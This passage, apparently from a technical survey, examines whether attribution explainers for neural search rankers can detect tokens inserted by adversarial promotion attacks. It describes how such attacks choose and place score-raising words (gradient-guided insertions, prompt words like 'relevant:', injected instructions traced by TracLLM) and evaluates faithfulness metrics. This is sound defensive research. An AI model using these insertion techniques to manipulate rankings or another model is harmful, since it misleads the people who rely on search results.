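| Random choice | 10 | 0.5 on average | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Explainer A | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Explainer A | 6 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Query matching | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

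Query matching finds more of the inserted tokens than explainer A with the same number of marks. An explainer that did no better than query matching over many pages might still be faithful, but it would be no use for finding inserted tokens, since query matching takes less computation.

Reporting recovery separately for inserted tokens that aren't in the query shows what the explainer adds beyond query matching. On this page those tokens are "relevant" and "fatigue". Query matching finds neither, and explainer A has neither in its top 10. But these two words didn't raise the score, so a faithful explainer should leave them out too. All three words that did raise the score are in the query, so this page is a poor test of whether an explainer can do more than match query words.

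A better test uses attacks in which words from outside the query raise the score, such as "tornadoes" in *BERT Rankers are Brittle* or the prompt word "relevant:". The tester would check whether the explainer ranked those words highly. Removing the query words from the explainer's list before counting frees their places in the top $k$ for other tokens.

Some attacks need a stronger baseline than exact matching. For example, a rule could use the same word vectors as Karmakar and colleagues to mark the word on each page closest to the average of the query's word vectors. This rule would find their inserted word on every page, except where the page already contained that word.

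The position of the added tokens can also reveal an attack. *BERT Rankers are Brittle* puts them all at the start of the document in its main tests, so a rule that marked the first few tokens would have perfect precision and recall. An explainer might also benefit from this placement. In the paper's test of six positions on ClueWeb09, changes at the start had by far the largest effect on rank, which suggests that a faithful explainer might rank early tokens highly even on clean pages. Inserting tokens at random positions, as Bastings and colleagues did, removes this advantage but may also weaken the attack.

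### When the attack and the explainer use the same calculation

Many attacks use gradients to decide which tokens to change, and a gradient explainer may then find those tokens partly because it repeats the attack's calculation. *PRADA* ranks a document's tokens by the squared length of a gradient and changes only those near the top. An explainer that uses gradient length ranks the tokens of the altered document by almost the same quantity. The two quantities differ because the attack computes its gradients on a stand-in ranker and for a different objective. The explainer's advantage is likely to be bigger the more closely the stand-in resembles the real ranker.

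*BERT Rankers are Brittle* chooses tokens with a method that has a similar overlap with gradient times input. It estimates how a new token would change the score by multiplying the gradient by the change in the embedding. Gradient times input also multiplies a gradient by an embedding, so it will tend to give these tokens high attributions.

For substitutions, a tester can measure the advantage by running the explainer on the clean page first. If the explainer's top tokens include 40% of the positions the attack changes before the attack and 45% after it, the explainer has hardly responded to the attack. It already ranked those positions highly, which is why the attack chose them.

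The attack by Karmakar and colleagues allows another check, because one variant uses gradients to place the word and another always puts the same word at the start of the document. If a gradient explainer does much better on the gradient-placed words but a deletion explainer doesn't, circularity is a likely cause. The comparison should use documents whose scores rose by similar amounts under both variants, because the gradient-placed words promoted documents in BERT's ranking far more often.

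Labels made by deleting tokens one at a time favor deletion explainers in the same way. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) proves a formal version of this, showing that occlusion gets the best possible result on two deletion-based metrics. The proof follows directly from the definitions, because occlusion's attributions are the measurements that those metrics check.

Adding words to the clean page gives a different set of labels from deleting them. The added "iron" has an effect of 0.5 by deletion but zero by addition, "deficiency" has an effect of 3.0 by deletion and 2.5 by addition, and "symptoms" has an effect of 1.0 by both. An explainer's agreement with both sets of labels is better evidence than its agreement with the deletion labels alone.

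In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) deliberately trained an explainer for image classifiers to optimize a standard evaluation measure, the area under the curve of the model's output as features are added in order of importance. This is reasonable if the measure captures what people want from an explanation. But a high score on it then shows only that the training worked, so the paper's results on several other measures matter more.

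### Insertions that an explainer should not find

The simplest control for circularity is to test an explainer on different kinds of attack. Gradient-based synonym substitution, fluent inserted sentences and repeated prompt words each favor different explainers. An explainer that recovers the score-raising tokens in all three is probably not just reproducing one attack's selection rule.

The second control inserts random tokens in the same number and positions as the attack's. *BERT Rankers are Brittle* used random tokens to test the attack itself, and these moved documents much less than the chosen tokens did. Random tokens can also test an explainer. If its recall is 0.60 on the seller's five words and 0.50 on five random words that left the score unchanged, most of its apparent success comes from marking words that don't fit the page. That might help spot clumsy edits, but it doesn't explain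 the promotion.

Random words are easy to tell apart from words chosen to match a query, so failed attacks, which are common, are also useful as controls. When Karmakar and colleagues inserted a word at the start of documents ranked by BERT, they failed to promote 43% of them on the 2019 queries and 56% on the 2020 queries. They chose every word by the same rule, so neither query matching nor similarity of meaning can separate the successes from the failures. An explainer that reflects the ranker should assign the word more importance where the attack succeeded.

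The tester should use insertions that barely changed the score as controls, since a score can rise without changing the rank. If attributions on the inserted word are as high for these controls as for successful insertions, they don't reflect the word's effect on the score.

### Faithfulness criteria that disagree

Faithfulness needs a test of its own. Let $R$ be the tokens that an explanation selects from document $d$, usually those with the highest attributions. Two common criteria, with the ranker's score in place of a classifier's probability, are

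$$\text{Comp}(R) = f(q,d) - f(q,d_{-R}), \qquad \text{Suff}(R) = f(q,d) - f(q,d_{R})$$

where $d_{-R}$ is the document without those tokens and $d_R$ contains nothing else. High comprehensiveness means that the score falls a long way without the selected tokens. Low sufficiency means that they hold up most of the score on their own. Infidelity compares sizes as well. For random sets $S$ of deleted tokens and attributions $\phi_i$, it is

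$$\text{Infid}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_S\left[\left(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i - \big(f(q,d)-f(q,d_{-S})\big)\right)^2\right]$$

and a lower value is better.

These criteria can rank the same explanations in different orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a model that has four features and gives a score of 20. Deleting each feature alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three sets of attributions, selecting the top two features from each:

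| Attributions | Selected features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each criterion ranks a different set of attributions first. The first set has a perfect infidelity score because this version of the metric deletes one feature at a time, and the attributions are exactly the score drops from those deletions. This is circular in the same way as deletion labels. But features 1 and 2 alone score only 1 out of 20, so this set comes last on sufficiency.

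Shanklin and colleagues argue that the disagreement arises because explanations are ambiguous. A list of tokens could mean that the score depends on them, or that they would be enough to produce it. The tester has to choose the interpretation that suits the purpose. For a promoted page, the natural interpretation is that removing the tokens would undo the promotion, which is closer to comprehensiveness. Sufficiency fits less well, since the seller's words raised the score in combination with the rest of the page and might score poorly alone.

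An explanation method also needs a rule for dividing joint effects among features. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues about loan refusals, a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value assigns 2 to each of the paired features, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than any other single correction. A moderator would face the same problem with two inserted words that raise a page's rank only as a pair. The Shapley value might place both below another word, even though deleting either one of the pair would lower the page the most.

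All three criteria also use texts with words missing, which a ranker may handle badly. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) examines this problem and averages sufficiency over versions of a text that keep 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens. Keeping 5% of the supplement page would leave five words, which might not be grammatical. A low score could then be due to the strange input rather than a bad explanation.

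Comparisons are fairer when each explainer removes the same amount of text. Some newer tests use the full range of attribution values instead of a fixed number of tokens, so an explainer that spreads its attributions widely may remove more text than an explainer that concentrates them. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) therefore corrects for the expected loss of information.

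Results for different rankers are even harder to compare. Multiplying all of a ranker's scores by ten would leave every document's rank unchanged but make comprehensiveness ten times higher. Using probabilities limits the scores but does not solve the problem. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a way to inflate comprehensiveness and sufficiency by changing a model's confidence without changing its predictions or the explanations. For promoted pages, dividing each drop in score by the total rise from the attack at least removes the effect of scale.

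### Rating the ranker instead of the explainer

The fidelity figures for RankSHAP and its competitors rate explainers by how well they reproduce a ranker's order. *Evaluating the Explainability of Neural Rankers* (Pandian, Ganguly and MacAvaney, 2024) instead compares rankers by how well the same occlusion explainer explains each one. The explainer selects pieces of text, called rationales, from each top document, and the ranker scores the documents again using only those rationales. The first measure, mean rank correlation, compares the new order with the original one to test whether the rationales are sufficient to reproduce the ranking of the whole list.

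With one sentence per passage and the top 10 results, ColBERT had a correlation of 0.45. MonoElectra, a cross-encoder, had 0.42, although it ranked relevant passages higher. Using six windows of five words instead lowered these figures to 0.28 and 0.26. Pandian and colleagues suggest that sentences give higher correlations because they hold more of the content and because language models are biased toward well-formed text. The correlations also tended to rise as they kept more rationales, since the selected text came closer to the whole document.

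Their second measure, mean explanation relevance, compares rationales with passages that people judged relevant, so it doesn't measure recovery of the inserted tokens. If a ranker scored an attacked page highly because of the inserted word "hurricane", a faithful explainer would select it, and the measure would fall because the word isn't relevant to the query. The low value would reflect a fault in the ranker rather than the explainer.

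Pandian and colleagues say that their measures don't show how good an explanation method is. A low correlation could come from a ranker that relies a little on many parts of the text or from an explainer that selects the wrong text, and using the same explainer throughout doesn't show which. A tester could adapt the first measure by keeping the ranker fixed and varying the explainer, with the same amount of text each time. The occlusion formula for passages would also need to change for promotion attacks. It uses the absolute change in score, so an injected advertisement that lowered the score by 0.2 would get as much weight as a word that raised it by 0.2.

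## Why an accurate explanation can rank inserted tokens low

A faithful explainer can do badly at recovering inserted tokens because it divides up the page's current score, not the change in score that the attack caused.

Suppose a page's original word "anaemia" adds 3 points to its score and an inserted word, "fatigue", independently adds 2. The attack raises the score from 3 to 5, entirely because of "fatigue". A faithful explainer should still rank "anaemia" first, because it contributes more to the current score. On a real page, dozens of original words could outrank an inserted one in this way.

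### The comparison behind an attribution

Sarpong and Commey point out that most additive explainers, like integrated gradients, divide the difference between a page's score and a reference score among the page's tokens. For a promoted page, the reference is usually an empty or masked document rather than the clean version of the page.

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, show how much a feature's credit depends on the inputs used for comparison. In their example, a moving company's software recommends only applicants who are both male and good lifters. KernelSHAP, a Shapley explainer that fills in absent features from other applicants, gives a successful applicant's lifting ability 0.45 and being male 0.05, although equal credit seems right when both are required. The scores differ because 90% of the applicants are men. An explainer that filled in missing text from other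 search results might likewise give an inserted "iron" little credit if most of those pages already contained the word.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more general result about a class of methods that includes integrated gradients and SHAP, the family KernelSHAP belongs to. Two models can have identical attributions for an input yet respond quite differently when one feature changes. Without further assumptions, these attributions can't be relied on to predict the response better than guessing.

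The proof concerns features that take many values, such as the entries of an embedding, so it doesn't apply directly to tokens that are either present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues also advise defining the exact question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it, and this advice does apply to tokens. For an inserted word, it means scoring the page with and without that word.

### When an inserted word needs an original one

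Suppose a page already contains "deficiency", which we can call $y$, and an attacker inserts "iron", $x$, in front of it. The rest of the page stays the same, and the ranker gives these invented scores:

| Tokens present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| $x$ only | 0 |
| $y$ only (the clean version) | 1 |
| Both (the attacked page) | 5 |

Inserting $x$ raised the score by 4. Each token's Shapley value is the average of what it adds to the score over the two possible orders of adding the tokens. The inserted $x$ adds 0 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its value is 2. The original $y$ adds 1 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its value is 3 and it ranks above $x$.

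Single deletion produces the same order. Deleting $x$ lowers the score by 4, exactly the amount the attack added, while deleting $y$ lowers it by 5. Ranking $y$ first therefore correctly describes the current score.

More generally, let $a$ be what $y$ adds alone, $b$ what $x$ adds alone, and $c$ the extra gain when both are present. Then

$$\phi_x = b + \frac{c}{2}, \qquad \phi_y = a + \frac{c}{2}$$

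The two tokens split the joint gain equally, so the one that adds more alone ranks higher. An inserted token that works only in combination will therefore rank below any partner that adds something by itself. Its share also shrinks as the number of partners grows. If the extra 4 points required $x$ and three original words together, each of the four would get 1 point.

The inserted token can even get a Shapley value of zero. Suppose the other scores stay the same, but "iron" without "deficiency" makes the page seem to be about ironing clothes, so $x$ alone scores −4. Then $x$ adds −4 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, which averages to zero, although inserting it still raised the score by 4.

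Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that attempts to fix the mathematical problems with Shapley values create further complications, such as the need for causal reasoning. That seems to apply here, because what raised the score is a causal question.

### When two inserted words do the same job

In a second invented case, an attacker inserts two tokens that add 4 points to the score, whether one or both are present. Deleting either one leaves the score unchanged, so single deletion gives both tokens zero. With the Shapley value, the token added first gets the 4 points, and averaging over both orders gives each token 2.

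Scoring each token alone would solve this case but fail in the previous one:

| Method | Interaction: inserted $x$ | Interaction: original $y$ | Redundancy: each inserted token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the token alone | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Delete the token alone | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 3 | 2 |

In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of redundancy on language models that answer questions from long documents. They injected the same malicious instruction five times into each document, split the text into 100-word passages and used each method to identify the passages that had caused the wrong answer. On three datasets, single deletion had a precision of 0.17 to 0.21. A Shapley method that sampled just five random orders reached 0.68 to 0.79.

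Scoring each passage alone reached 0.94 to 0.98 and took at most about 1% of the Shapley method's running time. It was well suited to this attack because one copy of the instruction was usually enough. The models tested were not rankers, but five copies of "relevant:" could pose the same problem for a deletion explainer.

Even with Shapley values, each copy of an inserted token gets less credit as the number of copies grows. If any one of five copies were enough to add the full 4 points to a document's score, each copy would get 0.8, and an original word worth 1 point would rank above them all.

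The Shapley value can also overrate an inserted token. Suppose one of the two interchangeable tokens was already on the clean page. Inserting the other added nothing to the score, but the Shapley value still gives it 2. A tester who counted this as a successful recovery would credit the explainer for marking a word that had no effect on the page's rank.

### Broken text and long sentences

Measuring a token's importance by deleting it can rank inserted tokens low, because deleting an original word often breaks the grammar of a sentence, while deleting a stray word that an attacker added usually repairs it. If removing "of" from an original sentence on the supplement page lowered the score by 0.6 points because of the broken grammar, "of" would rank above the added "iron", whose removal lowers the score by 0.5.

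Rankers react to damaged text, as Kim and colleagues found with shortened queries. This is probably less of a problem for explainers that change only the document.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* argues that a model's response to unfamiliar inputs like these depends partly on random factors in training, such as its starting weights. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, object to zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks for a similar reason. They train a language model on partly masked text so that a mask represents missing information. A search company could train a ranker this way, but the explanations would describe the new ranker, which might not have promoted the attacked page.

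An accurate explanation can also rank the tokens of a long insertion low because the credit is split among them. The CRAFT attack inserts sentences of about 20 tokens. If such a sentence raised a page's score by 4 points and its tokens shared the credit equally, each would get 0.2. Ten original words with scores of 0.3 each would then fill the top 10, and recall at 10 would be zero, even though the sentence contributed 4 points and those ten words contributed 3 in total.

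Adding up the attributions within each sentence helps if they come from a method that divides the whole score among the tokens, such as the Shapley value. It may not help with single deletion, because removing any one word from a wordy sentence can leave the score almost unchanged. Every token in the sentence could then get an attribution near zero, and their sum would also be near zero.

### Explaining the difference between two versions

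A tester who has the clean page can explain the change in score, for example by explaining both pages and subtracting each token's attribution on the clean page from its attribution on the attacked page. An inserted token's attribution on the clean page counts as zero. In the interaction case, the original $y$ has an attribution of 1 on the clean page and 3 on the attacked page, so it gains 2. The inserted $x$ also gains 2. The gains add up to the full rise of 4, but $x$ and $y$ are tied, so even this method doesn't single out the inserted token.

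In the notation above, $x$ gains $b + c/2$ and $y$ gains $c/2$, so they tie because $x$ adds nothing alone. Subtraction removes $y$'s earlier contribution and leaves only the joint gain to share. If $x$ alone scored 0.5 and the other three scores stayed the same, $x$ would gain 2.25 and $y$ 1.75.

*Delta-Audit* (2025) uses the same subtraction to compare two versions of a model on one input. Comparing two versions of a page this way requires two explanations instead of one, and the difference includes the errors of both. If those errors are independent and similar in size, the error in the difference is about 1.4 times the error in a single explanation. This increase could be a serious problem for an explainer as unstable as EXS.

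An explainer can instead use the clean page as the reference and divide the rise among the edits alone. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, do this for banks that need to know why one loss forecast differs from the last. They switch inputs from their old values to their new ones in every combination and compute Shapley values for the changes. In the interaction case, $x$ is the only change, so it gets all 4 points.

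As with integrated gradients, using the clean page as the reference reveals which tokens changed. The method can therefore measure how much each known edit contributed, but it can't test whether an explainer finds $x$.

With $k$ edits, the exact calculation needs $2^k$ scores. A 20-token insertion would need 1,048,576 if each token counted as a separate edit. Mei and Lin describe a version that needs fewer scores, the Owen value, which puts the edits into groups and considers only orders that finish one group before starting the next. Dividing the 20 tokens into five phrases of four would reduce the number of scores to at most 1,152.

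Keeping phrases together should also leave the text less broken, since most phrases are either complete or absent. But the Owen value generally differs from the ordinary Shapley value and depends on the grouping. The tester should therefore choose the phrases before looking at any attributions, as Mei and Lin advise for their own groups.

### Removing several tokens together

Removing tokens in groups doesn't require the clean version. In the redundancy case, deleting both inserted tokens lowers the score by 4, revealing the effect that single deletions missed. But it is hard to choose the groups. A 100-token page has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, so testing every small group soon takes a lot of computation. Deleting one whole sentence at a time takes much less, since a page with eight sentences needs only eight deletions.

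Wang and colleagues' system splits a text into groups, scores each group, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and halves them, repeating this until each remaining group contains a single piece of text. In the test with repeated instructions, it had a precision of 0.94 to 0.98. Scoring each passage alone did equally well in that test, and the system can include that method among the several it combines, so it is unclear how much the group search contributed.

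They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the search with Shapley values finds every responsible text when the output requires all of those texts or when any one of them is enough to produce it. But an original text can be responsible too. In the interaction case, the search should return both $x$ and $y$ without indicating which one the attacker added.

*TracLLM* also averages only the largest of the contributions a text makes across different orders. Keeping only the larger of each token's two contributions would give $x$ 4 points and $y$ 5. The value for $x$ would then match the rise from the attack, but $y$ would still rank first.

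Removing a long original sentence might also cause a bigger drop than removing a short inserted one, just because the long sentence contains more of the page's content. After a synonym attack, properly undoing a group of edits requires the clean version of the page.

### Measuring interactions directly

The tester can instead give a number to each pair of tokens. If $v$ is the score with only the listed tokens present, the interaction between $x$ and $y$ is

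$$I(x,y) = v(\{x,y\}) - v(\{x\}) - v(\{y\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

In the interaction case this is $5 - 0 - 1 + 0 = 4$. In the redundancy case it is $4 - 4 - 4 + 0 = -4$. A positive value means the tokens add more together than separately, and a negative value means they duplicate each other. This measure doesn't need the clean version either, but it is symmetric, so it identifies the pair but not which token was inserted.

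For a 100-token page, measuring every pair of tokens with the rest of the text in place takes 5,051 runs of the ranker: one for the full page, 100 with one token missing and 4,950 with two missing. Larger combinations are the main obstacle, because the page has about 75 million sets of five tokens.

In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) avoid checking every combination of words by assuming that only a few interactions matter. They choose which words to mask so that a limited number of runs is enough to identify the important combinations. With their published settings, a 100-token page would take roughly 25,000 runs. They report that the method can handle about 1,000 inputs, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods.

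Kang and colleagues give the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Explainers that give each word a single number mark "never" and "fails" as positive, while SPEX identifies the two words as a combination. On long inputs, SPEX reproduced the models' outputs up to 20% more faithfully than single-word methods. They tested it on sentiment classification and question answering, so its performance on rankers is unknown. SPEX also masks words, so broken text could affect its results too.

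*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020) reduces computation by considering only interactions between neighbouring stretches of text. This assumes that words interact most strongly with those around them. Promotion attacks may not fit that assumption, because a word inserted at the start of a page could raise the score by combining with an original word several sentences later.

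## What experiments have found about explanations and adversarial tokens

No published experiment seems to have measured how often explainers mark the inserted tokens in documents promoted by an attack on a neural ranker. A little-known one may exist, but the known evidence is indirect.

The Indian Statistical Institute would be a natural place for such a test, because researchers there have worked on both attacks and explainers. In the master's dissertation *Word Level Attack for Text Ranking*, Karmakar (2025) measured how adding or substituting one word changes a document's ranking score. Debapriyo Majumdar supervised both this dissertation and Agarwal's thesis on pointwise explainers, written a year earlier. Sourav Saha worked on both the later attack paper and the ir_explain library.

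The attack studies measure changes in score and rank, while the explainer studies use documents that nobody attacked. The closest overlap is the three harmless edits that replaced most of an EXS explanation. Saha and colleagues give five demonstrations of their library, but none involves a promotion attack. Karmakar and colleagues plan to extend their attack to black-box access, rankers built on large language models and edits of several words, but they don't mention testing explainers.

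A direct test could be quite simple. If an attack inserts one word into each document, that word is the single correct answer, and ir_explain accepts any ranked list, including one that contains attacked documents. The test would mainly need enough documents. If an explainer found the inserted word in 60% of 40 documents, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way, compared with about 5 points for 400 documents. Both figures assume that the documents are independent, but those retrieved for the same query probably aren't, so the tester should use many queries.

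### Adding an explanation's words to a document

Lyu's (2025) thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Interpretability in Neural Information Retrieval*, links research on attacks and explanations. Lyu co-wrote both *BERT Rankers are Brittle* and the paper on MULTIPLEX, the listwise method that explains a ranking with extra query terms. In the thesis introduction, Lyu writes that interpreting models has helped to identify adversarial snippets in applications including language and vision, but the experiments on text rankers don't test this claim.

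In one test, adding MULTIPLEX's terms to low-ranked documents raised them more than adding terms from other methods, one of which simply used the words of the query. This is roughly the reverse of using explanations to detect adversarial tokens.

This supports the claim that MULTIPLEX finds words the ranker rewards. The comparison with the query words is less convincing. The explainers could supply up to ten terms, while many queries have only two or three words, so some of the difference might come from adding more text.

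The test also doesn't show that an explainer can find the words that promoted a particular page. If MULTIPLEX explains the list for "symptoms of iron deficiency" with "anaemia" and "ferritin", and adding both words lifts a low-ranked page by 40 places, the explanation passes Lyu's test. But if the supplement seller's page rose because of an added "deficiency", the explanation doesn't include the word responsible.

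One of the competing explainers was DeepLIFT, a white-box method that assigns attributions to the words in each document. Lyu averaged each word's attributions across the whole list and used the highest-scoring words as the explanation. On ClueWeb09, the simple rankers reproduced 81% of BERT's document pairs from the query alone, but only 77% with DeepLIFT's words. For the DPR ranker, the figure fell from 81% to 68%. Averaging may be part of the reason, since a word that matters greatly in one document can almost disappear from an average across 100, and an inserted word is likely to follow this pattern.

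### Whether explanations change when an attack succeeds

Manna and Sett (2024) come closer to combining attacks with explainers in their study of text classifiers, *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*. They assume that if a small edit changes a model's answer, the model must have reasoned differently, so a faithful explanation should change too. They call the size of the change in the explanation adversarial sensitivity.

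Manna and Sett fine-tuned BERT and its smaller version, DistilBERT, on three datasets: film-review sentences (SST-2), tweets that may contain hate speech, and news stories sorted by topic (AG News). They then altered the texts with three attacks, one that substituted similar words, one that changed characters within words, and one that swapped details such as names, places and numbers. They kept an altered text only if the classifier gave it a new label with at least 70% confidence.

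They explained each text before and after the attack and compared the two orders of words. Their distance is

$$d = \frac{1 - \tau}{2}$$

where $\tau$ is a version of Kendall's tau that can handle lists of different lengths. Leaving ties aside, $d$ is the share of word pairs that switch order. It is 0 for identical orders, 0.5 for unrelated ones and 1 for a complete reversal.

These are some of the results for BERT, with comprehensiveness, a deletion test, in the last column:

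| Explainer | SST-2, similar words | SST-2, names and numbers | AG News, names and numbers | SST-2, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| SHAP | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradient times input | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Gradient times input | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradient | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Gradient | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

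The third row is the standard form of integrated gradients, and the fifth omits the multiplication by the input. Manna and Sett conclude that LIME, SHAP and the two methods that multiply by the input respond well to attacks, and that the plain gradient responds least.

### Why the distances are so large

A distance of 0.86 is surprisingly high. It means that changing something like a name or a number made LIME reverse the order of 86% of word pairs, although nearly all of the words stayed the same. This probably happened because Manna and Sett define a token's importance in relation to the model's own prediction. If an attack changes the prediction from positive to negative, the explanation switches from showing which words supported "positive" to showing which supported "negative".

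An invented classifier shows how much this matters. It adds up one number per word and calls a review positive if the total is above zero. An attack changes "a charming small film" to "a quaint small film":

| Word | Support for "positive" before | Support for "positive" after | Support for "negative" after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "charming", later "quaint" | 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| "film" | 1 | 1 | −1 |
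| "a" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "small" | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

If both explanations show the support for "positive", only one of the six word pairs switches order, and the distance is 0.17. If each explanation shows the support for the predicted label, five pairs switch and the distance is 0.83. The classifier and the attack are the same in both cases, and the attributions are exact.

The published results fit this account. Swapping names and numbers should leave most of the text unchanged, yet on the film reviews it produced the largest distances for LIME and SHAP. The plain gradient usually has no positive or negative sign, so a change of label can't reverse it, and its distance for this attack was almost zero. AG News has four topics, so evidence against one isn't automatically evidence for another, and the distances for LIME and SHAP were smaller there. Manna and Sett report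 this drop but don't connect it with the change of label. Explaining the same label before and after each attack would show whether the change of label caused the large distances.

A ranker's score measures relevance to the query both before and after a promotion attack, with no label for the attack to switch, so distances like 0.86 probably won't carry over to promoted documents. The order of explainers might not carry over either, if the signs of the attributions account for much of the gap between LIME and the plain gradient.

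The measure also has a weakness that doesn't depend on labels. An explainer that ordered words randomly would have an average distance of about 0.5, beating the plain gradient in every test and roughly matching the integrated gradient without its multiplication by the input. Manna and Sett present a high distance as a necessary but not sufficient condition for faithfulness.

### What adversarial sensitivity leaves out

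The distance doesn't show whether an explanation points to the changed words. In the invented review, the explanation for "negative" has a distance of 0.83 but ranks the changed word third out of four. That ranking is correct because "quaint" still slightly favors "positive". The attack worked by removing "charming", which strongly favored "positive".

Manna and Sett didn't report a recovery test, though they had most of what they needed for one. Comparing each original text with its altered version would reveal the changed words. But their attacks would have made the results harder to interpret. The similar-word attack chose which words to change by removing each word and measuring the effect on the prediction, and the character attack did the same by masking words. LIME and SHAP also remove or mask words, so they might rank the targeted words highly even before the attack.

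Manna and Sett avoided gradient-based attacks because these might favor gradient explainers. Their own attacks use a simple word-by-word rule, which they argue modern explainers don't use. This is true of LIME and SHAP, which change many words at once, but their calculations are still similar enough to those of the attacks to matter in a recovery test.

Some of the results also rest on weak data. The classifiers for hateful tweets were only 52% and 54% accurate, not much better than guessing between two labels, so it isn't clear what reasoning a faithful explanation of them would reveal. The attack on names and numbers seldom succeeded. BERT's accuracy on SST-2 was 92.4% before the attacks and 99.4% after this one. An attack can't correct a classifier's mistakes, so the two figures probably cover different sets of texts. Judging by the 99.4%, very few texts changed label, so the 0.86 and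 0.04 are probably averages over a small sample.

Deletion tests put the explainers in a different order. For BERT on the film reviews, Manna and Sett combined the results of the three attacks into one ranking and those of the deletion tests into another:

| Place | Adversarial sensitivity | Deletion tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated gradient times input | LIME |
| 2 | LIME | SHAP |
| 3 | SHAP | Integrated gradient times input |
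| 4 | Gradient times input | Gradient |
| 5 | Integrated gradient | Gradient times input |
| 6 | Gradient | Integrated gradient |

The two rankings order 11 of the 15 pairs of explainers the same way and have the same three at the top, although no explainer has the same place in both. The main exception to this agreement is the plain gradient. It moves from last place to fourth, above gradient times input.

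Manna and Sett see the differences as a reason to adopt their measure, adversarial sensitivity, because deletion tests give the model broken text. Deletion tests do have this problem, but that doesn't make adversarial sensitivity more accurate. LIME and SHAP do well on both kinds of test, which is modest evidence in favor of both methods for classifiers.

### Explainers on a ranker with known importances

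*Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models* tests explainers on an actual ranker, and one in which the correct answer can be read off. The ranker is a neural generalized additive model. It has a separate small network for each feature of a document and adds up their outputs:

$$f(d) = f_1(d_1) + f_2(d_2) + \dots + f_m(d_m)$$

Here $d_j$ is the value of feature $j$, and $f_j(d_j)$ is what that feature adds to the score. The features don't interact, so there are no joint gains to divide among them.

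The researchers used a public Yahoo dataset that describes each document with 700 numerical features, whose meanings are secret. They kept the 100 most useful features, trained the ranker and picked 20 test queries with 23 documents each. For each query, they explained the documents ranked second and tenth.

One experiment compared LIRME, three versions of EXS, standard LIME and KernelSHAP with four new variants of LIME. The variants differ in how they make altered copies of a document. One adds random noise to each feature, and another uses Latin hypercube sampling to spread the copies evenly across each feature's range. A random ordering of the features served as a baseline.

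Two measures compared each explanation with the true importances. Overlap takes the top features from both lists and combines the share in common over all list lengths. Rank-biased overlap, or RBO, gives more weight to the top of the list. With 5,000 altered copies, the results included:

| Explainer | Overlap, 2nd place | Overlap, 10th place | RBO, 2nd place | RBO, 10th place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
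| LIME with Latin hypercube sampling | 2.46 | 2.31 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| LIME with random noise | 2.44 | 2.31 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| EXS, score-based | 1.99 | 1.96 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| LIRME | 1.98 | 1.97 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| KernelSHAP | 1.96 | 1.98 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Random order | 1.93 | 1.93 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The overlap figures don't match the scale in the published formula, under which a perfect explanation of 100 features would score about 100. They are still useful for comparing methods with a random order. The best new variant beat the random order by 27% for documents in second place and by 20% for those in tenth, while LIRME, EXS and KernelSHAP were barely better than random. On RBO, almost no method differed clearly from random, and the top-k binary version of EXS was worse than random, at 0.15 and 0.16.

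The lists of features show a similar pattern. The ten features that appeared most often in LIRME's top ten for second-placed documents included none of the ten that most often belonged there. LIME with random noise got six of the ten right.

The overlap figures for the researchers' best variants were higher for documents in second place than in tenth, although the researchers say that most explanations were more faithful for tenth place. Nine of the ten features that most often mattered were the same in both places, so a faithful explainer should give similar explanations for the two documents. The researchers treat such similarity as a failure, but LIRME's fault was that it repeated the wrong features.

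### How far the additive test applies to words

LIRME and EXS might do better on text than these poor results suggest, because the test changed how both methods work. In the test, they sorted each feature's values into four ranges and recorded only whether an altered copy stayed in the original range, which discards a lot of information. On text, they remove words from a document, which is a clearer change.

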